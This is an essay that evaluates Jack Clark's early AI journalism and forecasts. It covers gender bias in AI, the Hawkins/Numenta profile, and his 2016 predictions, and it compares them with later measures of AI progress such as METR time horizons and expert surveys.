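The simple prediction that male teams would build machines biased towards men has fared worse. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that language models ranking CVs preferred those with women's names in only 11% of tests. But when An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs, the models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, though they marked Black men down. Results vary with the model and the task, but laboratories staffed mostly by men have evidently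 produced some systems that favour women.

One blogger who reposted Clark's article in 2016 thought no workforce could remove bias completely, because somebody has to score a system's answers and the system picks up that person's judgement. The point was shrewd, since companies now train chatbots partly on human ratings.

Clark's claim about data held up, and his claim about teams held up in part. The shortage of women has eased but persists. In LinkedIn figures that the World Economic Forum published in 2025, women were about 29% of members who listed AI engineering skills, up from about 24% in 2018. Clark's 13.7% covered a narrower group, researchers at a specialist conference, so comparing it with the LinkedIn figures overstates the rise.

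*Misandry bias* (2016), a blog post written the same week, objected that women were free to enter the field and chose not to. It cited research in which employers preferred a woman to an equally qualified man by two to one, and complained that Clark had given no example of AI that the imbalance had harmed. The last complaint was partly fair, because Clark's speech recognition case was hypothetical. There were real cases of biased AI, such as the Google Photos software that labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, but they did not show that the sex of the engineers caused the bias.

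The argument from choice is weaker. The two-to-one figure probably comes from a 2015 study of professors judging imaginary candidates for university posts, which is weak evidence about working in a technology company. Women's choices also depend on conditions. Digital Trends' *Will AI built by a ‘sea of dudes’ understand women?* noted that women's share of computing jobs had fallen since 1990 while other sciences were becoming more mixed, and that some people blamed an unwelcoming or hostile culture. A fixed lack of interest would not explain the fall. Even if women stayed away freely, software that misunderstands some of its users would still need fixing.

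### The Hawkins profile

In March 2014, The Register ran a feature that backed a rival to deep learning. Clark probably wrote it, since he was reporting for the site from San Francisco and the interview took place nearby. But his authorship is less certain than it is for his Bloomberg stories, so the verdict on this feature should count for less.

Jeff Hawkins believed that intelligence depends on prediction over time. His company, Numenta, was building software to take in a stream of changing data, find patterns without knowing where the data came from, and predict what would come next. He compared it to a listener who hears a musician play for several days, learns her style, expects certain things and notices when she starts making more mistakes. Numenta's commercial product, Grok, applied this approach to servers on Amazon's cloud.

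Hawkins also thought that the whole neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, runs on a single algorithm, and he wanted to copy it in much more biological detail than neural networks do. He dismissed the units in one of Geoffrey Hinton's networks as "not even close" to real neurons. Hinton answered that researchers should start with methods that work, make them more like the brain, and keep the changes that help. He judged a method by its results, while Hawkins thought that a method based on the wrong principles would eventually stop producing good ones.

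A careful reader of The Register's article on Hawkins would have concluded that he was a long shot worth watching. The headline on the site suggested that his work "could kill off neural networks". The text was also favorable to him, and an unofficial copy, The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014), includes the opinion that Numenta's technology "may trounce" the efforts of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. But the writer also warned that Hawkins might have wasted his life, and reported that some academics distrusted him because he had published few peer-reviewed papers. Hinton praised his insights but called his algorithms "disappointing".

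His prediction that deep learning might be a dead end did not hold up, nor did the suggestion that he might displace it. Neural networks came to handle sequences themselves. Google researchers were using them to translate whole sentences before the end of 2014, and in 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, made the best forecast in the feature. He correctly expected deep learning to deal more with change over time as it moved from still images to video and from short phrases to whole sentences.

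Hawkins was wrong to call computer vision a dead end, but he was right about other things. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a sequence, which is close to what he thought intelligence required. He also complained that researchers had reduced vision to the study of still pictures and left out movement, which he considered the most important part. Models were still weak at active looking in 2026, so he had identified a real problem.

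His project continues on a small scale. In January 2025 Numenta announced that it would move the work to an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, with seven full-time employees. Numenta itself would use its neuroscience research to improve deep learning, the approach its founder had doubted.

The new project builds on the idea that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, each of which can learn whole objects. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, Hawkins compares a column to a fingertip, which feels only one small patch at a time but can learn the shape of a cup by moving over it. To do this, the column must track where the finger is relative to the cup. The project's software, Monty, copies this arrangement with modules that can each take input from a camera, touch sensor or other device.

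*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation". Learning takes little computation because Monty changes only the part of its model that corresponds to the place it is sensing. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that it also compares well with deep learning on the computation needed to recognise objects. These tests measure efficiency on a narrow task, and Monty does not do the kind of work a language model does. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins's goals for 2026 included attracting more outside researchers and building a platform for them. By April 2026 the team had a working prototype in a physics simulator and was improving how Monty represents objects made of other objects, according to the project's *2026/04* (2026).

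## How much progress did Clark himself expect, and what did he miss?

Clark's Bloomberg stories show what he thought was worth printing, but rarely how far he expected AI to go. A post on his personal site and a private message to a colleague are better evidence, because he wrote both in 2016, before anyone knew the outcome.

### What he wrote in 2016

Clark opened his post of 3 April 2016, *Why AI development is going to get even faster*, with his own prediction that AI development would speed up. He based it on researchers in other fields having begun to use neural networks, so that ideas would now flow in both directions, rather than on the usual reasons, such as more money, faster computers and cheap data. Google, for example, had shown robotic arms that learned to pick up objects of any shape, building on work at Berkeley. Brendan Frey's company Deep Genomics was applying machine learning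 to the genome, which people read badly because they never evolved an instinct for it. In the other direction, Benjamin Recht of Berkeley wanted to bring control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots, into neural networks.

Clark credited the gist of this to a book of interviews by David Beyer, so he was partly reporting other people's predictions. He then added a "personal intuition" that deep learning would spread to ever more disciplines, given large datasets, powerful computers and interested experts. This prediction held up, but it was fairly safe for someone who had just read ten interviews with people in the field. In October 2026 he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that AI was solving old problems in mathematics, designing viruses and operating laboratory equipment (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

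On 2 August 2016, Clark messaged Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg colleague, that he was leaving to study AI and then work in it, because "AI is more important than anything else". Weisenthal read the message aloud ten years later on Odd Lots, the Bloomberg podcast he co-hosts, when Clark was a guest. The quotation comes from The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. The message cannot be scored as a forecast because it includes no target date and no measure of importance.

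His resignation is more informative. Barr (2025), in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, recalls telling Clark that the move was a terrible idea because OpenAI was obscure and had no visible source of money beyond Elon Musk. Clark gave up a stable job anyway. Still, someone who saw only a one-in-five chance that AI would change the world could sensibly have done the same.

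### What he and his editor remember

When Weisenthal asked Clark what he had seen by August 2016, Clark said he had spent two years printing out AI papers and graphing progress in computer vision and in how well programs played Atari games. He said he saw the beginning of an exponential curve in vision, sound, video and gameplay, and concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology at an early stage.

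His articles show that he was charting progress, but only his memory supports the claim that he saw the same curve everywhere at the time. His review of 2015 had six charts, and its text covers image recognition and video games. It mentions Skype's speech translation but no trend in sound or video, and it does not describe any trend as exponential. An exponential curve would have fitted the four ImageNet error rates he had, but so would other curves.

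Clark also said that he had pitched a story about Nvidia chips being used in every AI research paper, but had failed to get it published. The observation was sound. The Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, for example, reported training its network on two Nvidia gaming cards. If Bloomberg had run the story, it might have been his best implied forecast, because Nvidia became the dominant supplier of AI chips and investors could have acted on it. But the pitch can't count in his favour, because nobody kept a list of his other rejected pitches.

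Barr remembers that Clark was "obsessed" with AI in 2015 and "constantly pushed" to write about it. This is good evidence, because Barr worked with Clark and his story is partly unflattering to himself. But he was writing in 2025, after Clark's success, and he exaggerates when he says that very few people were thinking about AI in 2015. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, put attendance at that December's Montreal conference at almost 4,000, nearly double the year before. According to 字母榜, Andrej Karpathy, who was then a doctoral student, recalls more specifically that Clark was the only technology reporter he kept replying to, because Clark read the papers and asked good technical questions.

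Clark now has a large stake in how people tell this story. 字母榜 cites a Forbes estimate of his fortune, $15.5 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic benefits from having a founder who saw AI coming. This is a reason to give more weight to what he wrote in 2016 than to his later account, though not to dismiss that account.

### The job request

The story of the interview with Greg Brockman also comes from Clark, who told it to the music producer Rick Rubin. According to 字母榜, he said that when he asked Brockman how he could work for OpenAI, he knew at once that he could no longer be an objective journalist. He stayed in touch with OpenAI over the following months. The conference was probably the one in Montreal, because OpenAI announced its existence that week. If so, his review of 2015 appeared within days of the interview, and all of his 2016 work came after it.

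In the April post, an awkward example, Clark quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and praises Alec Radford's work while reporting that OpenAI had just hired him. The post does not mention that Clark had asked OpenAI for a job. His Bloomberg work raises the same problem. In a conversation Barr reproduces, Clark confirms that he wrote a story about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several co-authors, one of whom worked at OpenAI. Clark's resignation became public about six weeks after the paper came out.

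Clark's hope of joining OpenAI is more reason to doubt his choice of subjects than to doubt the figures and quotations in his later Bloomberg stories. His correct forecasts are still correct, and his wish to work there suggests that he believed what he wrote.

### Was progress speeding up?

Jeff Dean told Clark in December 2015 that the pace of progress was "actually speeding up", and four months later Clark predicted that it would speed up further. Testing these claims requires scores for systems from before and after 2015, on a scale where every step represents the same amount of improvement.

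Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A benchmark can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. For example, the ImageNet winner's error fell by 4.7 percentage points in 2013, 5.0 in 2014 and 3.1 in 2015, so progress seems to slow in 2015. As a share of the previous year's error, the falls were 29%, 43% and 46%, so progress seems to speed up.

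The best recent measures have the same weakness, but they agree with each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, researchers fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of four measures showed a speedup since 2023. Two separate straight lines predicted those three best, which suggests a jump when reasoning models arrived rather than a steady acceleration.

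The other measure is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

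From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or growth of about ten times a year. Steady doubling already adds more hours each year than the year before, but a shorter doubling time is a stronger kind of acceleration because the growth rate itself has risen. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after an earlier METR update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures showed no sign of one.

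None of these data go back to 2015, when Dean made his claim, but a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues offers some evidence from the time. In it, 67% of machine learning researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said the first half. Their median career was only six years long, so the typical respondent was comparing roughly 2013–2016 with 2010–2013. The survey shows that many researchers shared Dean's view, but it recorded impressions rather than measuring progress, so his claim cannot be scored.

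Clark's prediction was partly right. On the best measures available, the pace did increase, but the clearest speedup came eight years later and had little to do with his explanation. Other fields did contribute, and the technique behind most recent image generators grew out of a 2015 paper inspired by the physics of diffusion. But the causes Clark set aside, above all money and computing power, mattered far more. In 2026 he told Odd Lots that he had repeatedly learned the "bitter lesson" at OpenAI, referring to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power beat specialised designs.

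### Language models

The biggest omission in Clark's articles is the language model trained at ever greater scale. His RankBrain story did mention a conversational model from Google, probably the one described in "A Neural Conversational Model", a June 2015 paper by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They trained a network on film subtitles and help-desk conversations to predict the next reply, without giving it any rules of grammar or conversation. It could manage a short exchange but contradicted itself between answers.

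There were other signs. In May 2015 Karpathy published a popular blog post about small networks that learned to predict text one character at a time and then produced imitation Shakespeare and plausible-looking computer code. At the Montreal conference, Andrew Dai and Le presented a way of training a network to predict unlabelled text and then reusing it for other tasks. In February 2016 Google researchers reported a large improvement on a standard test of word prediction, which Clark could have added to his charts. Their best single model reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, from 51.3 to 30.0.

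A careful reporter could therefore have written by spring 2016 that networks were getting much better at producing text. Clark was well placed to write this because he read papers and Karpathy answered his questions. But his contemporaries missed the improvement too. Mallah sorted the main developments of 2015 into five categories of intelligence and named none of them for language.

Predicting where this would lead was much harder. Google did not introduce the transformer until 2017, and researchers only worked out in 2020 how reliably language models improve with size, data and compute. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Clark had worked at OpenAI for about four years by then, but according to 字母榜, he recalls being shocked that GPT-3 performed as well as the calculations had predicted.

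Clark came closer in the April post than in his Bloomberg articles. He called unsupervised learning, in which computers learn without explicit rewards or signals, the "trillion-dollar" unknown in AI. Language models turned out to be a large part of the solution, because they can learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. Clark had identified the right problem, but the solutions he discussed were generative models that let computers "dream".

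A reply to a reader under the post, apparently by Clark, went further. It described "a big text-processing engine" that would respond to queries by choosing the right APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) to fetch and store data. According to the reply, this would probably take a combination of deep learning, reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning. That is close to how AI agents work in 2026 and how companies train them. The reply deserves some credit, but it was a hypothetical example in a comment section, and he thought people were probably already working on it.

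### What the experts expected

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a survey by Grace and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it covers the people Clark was interviewing. The team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the Montreal conference or the year's other main machine learning conference, and 352 replied. For each task, respondents estimated either the chance that AI would be able to do it by given years or the years by which that chance would reach given levels. The table shows the median date for a 50% chance.

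| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

The researchers underestimated progress in writing, code and mathematics and overestimated it in laundry, so Clark's failure to foresee capable language models was common in 2016, even among specialists. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the question. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within about 122 years.

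### Coding and the forecast of March 2025

Clark continued to underestimate AI after he joined the industry. On Odd Lots he said he had not expected companies to have "functionally automated" all of coding by June 2026. He had expected the technology to keep improving, but less dramatically than some colleagues expected. He said Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024 and that some no longer programmed at all. The amount of code is a weak measure of useful work, and Anthropic sells coding tools, but his surprise is credible because admitting it doesn't flatter him as a forecaster. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) had already described him as repeatedly underestimating AI progress.

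Professional forecasters have struggled too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the longest horizon METR reported in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

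Clark's March 2025 forecast is far more specific than anything in his articles. Willison (2025), in *Politico*, quotes him as saying that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, navigate computer interfaces, reason autonomously over complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots. Clark introduced this as a notion that "we" have, and Anthropic gave the US government the same dates that month, so it was the company's forecast as well as his. Willison, a software developer, wrote that he usually ignores such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter.

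By December 2026 much of this has come true. Models complete long tasks on their own, can run some laboratory equipment, and have solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. It is doubtful whether they have the judgement that Nobel laureates need to choose what to work on. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Clark himself said in June that AI agents tend to do formulaic research unless a person gives them a direction. If "early 2027" means by the end of March, the forecast has almost four months left.
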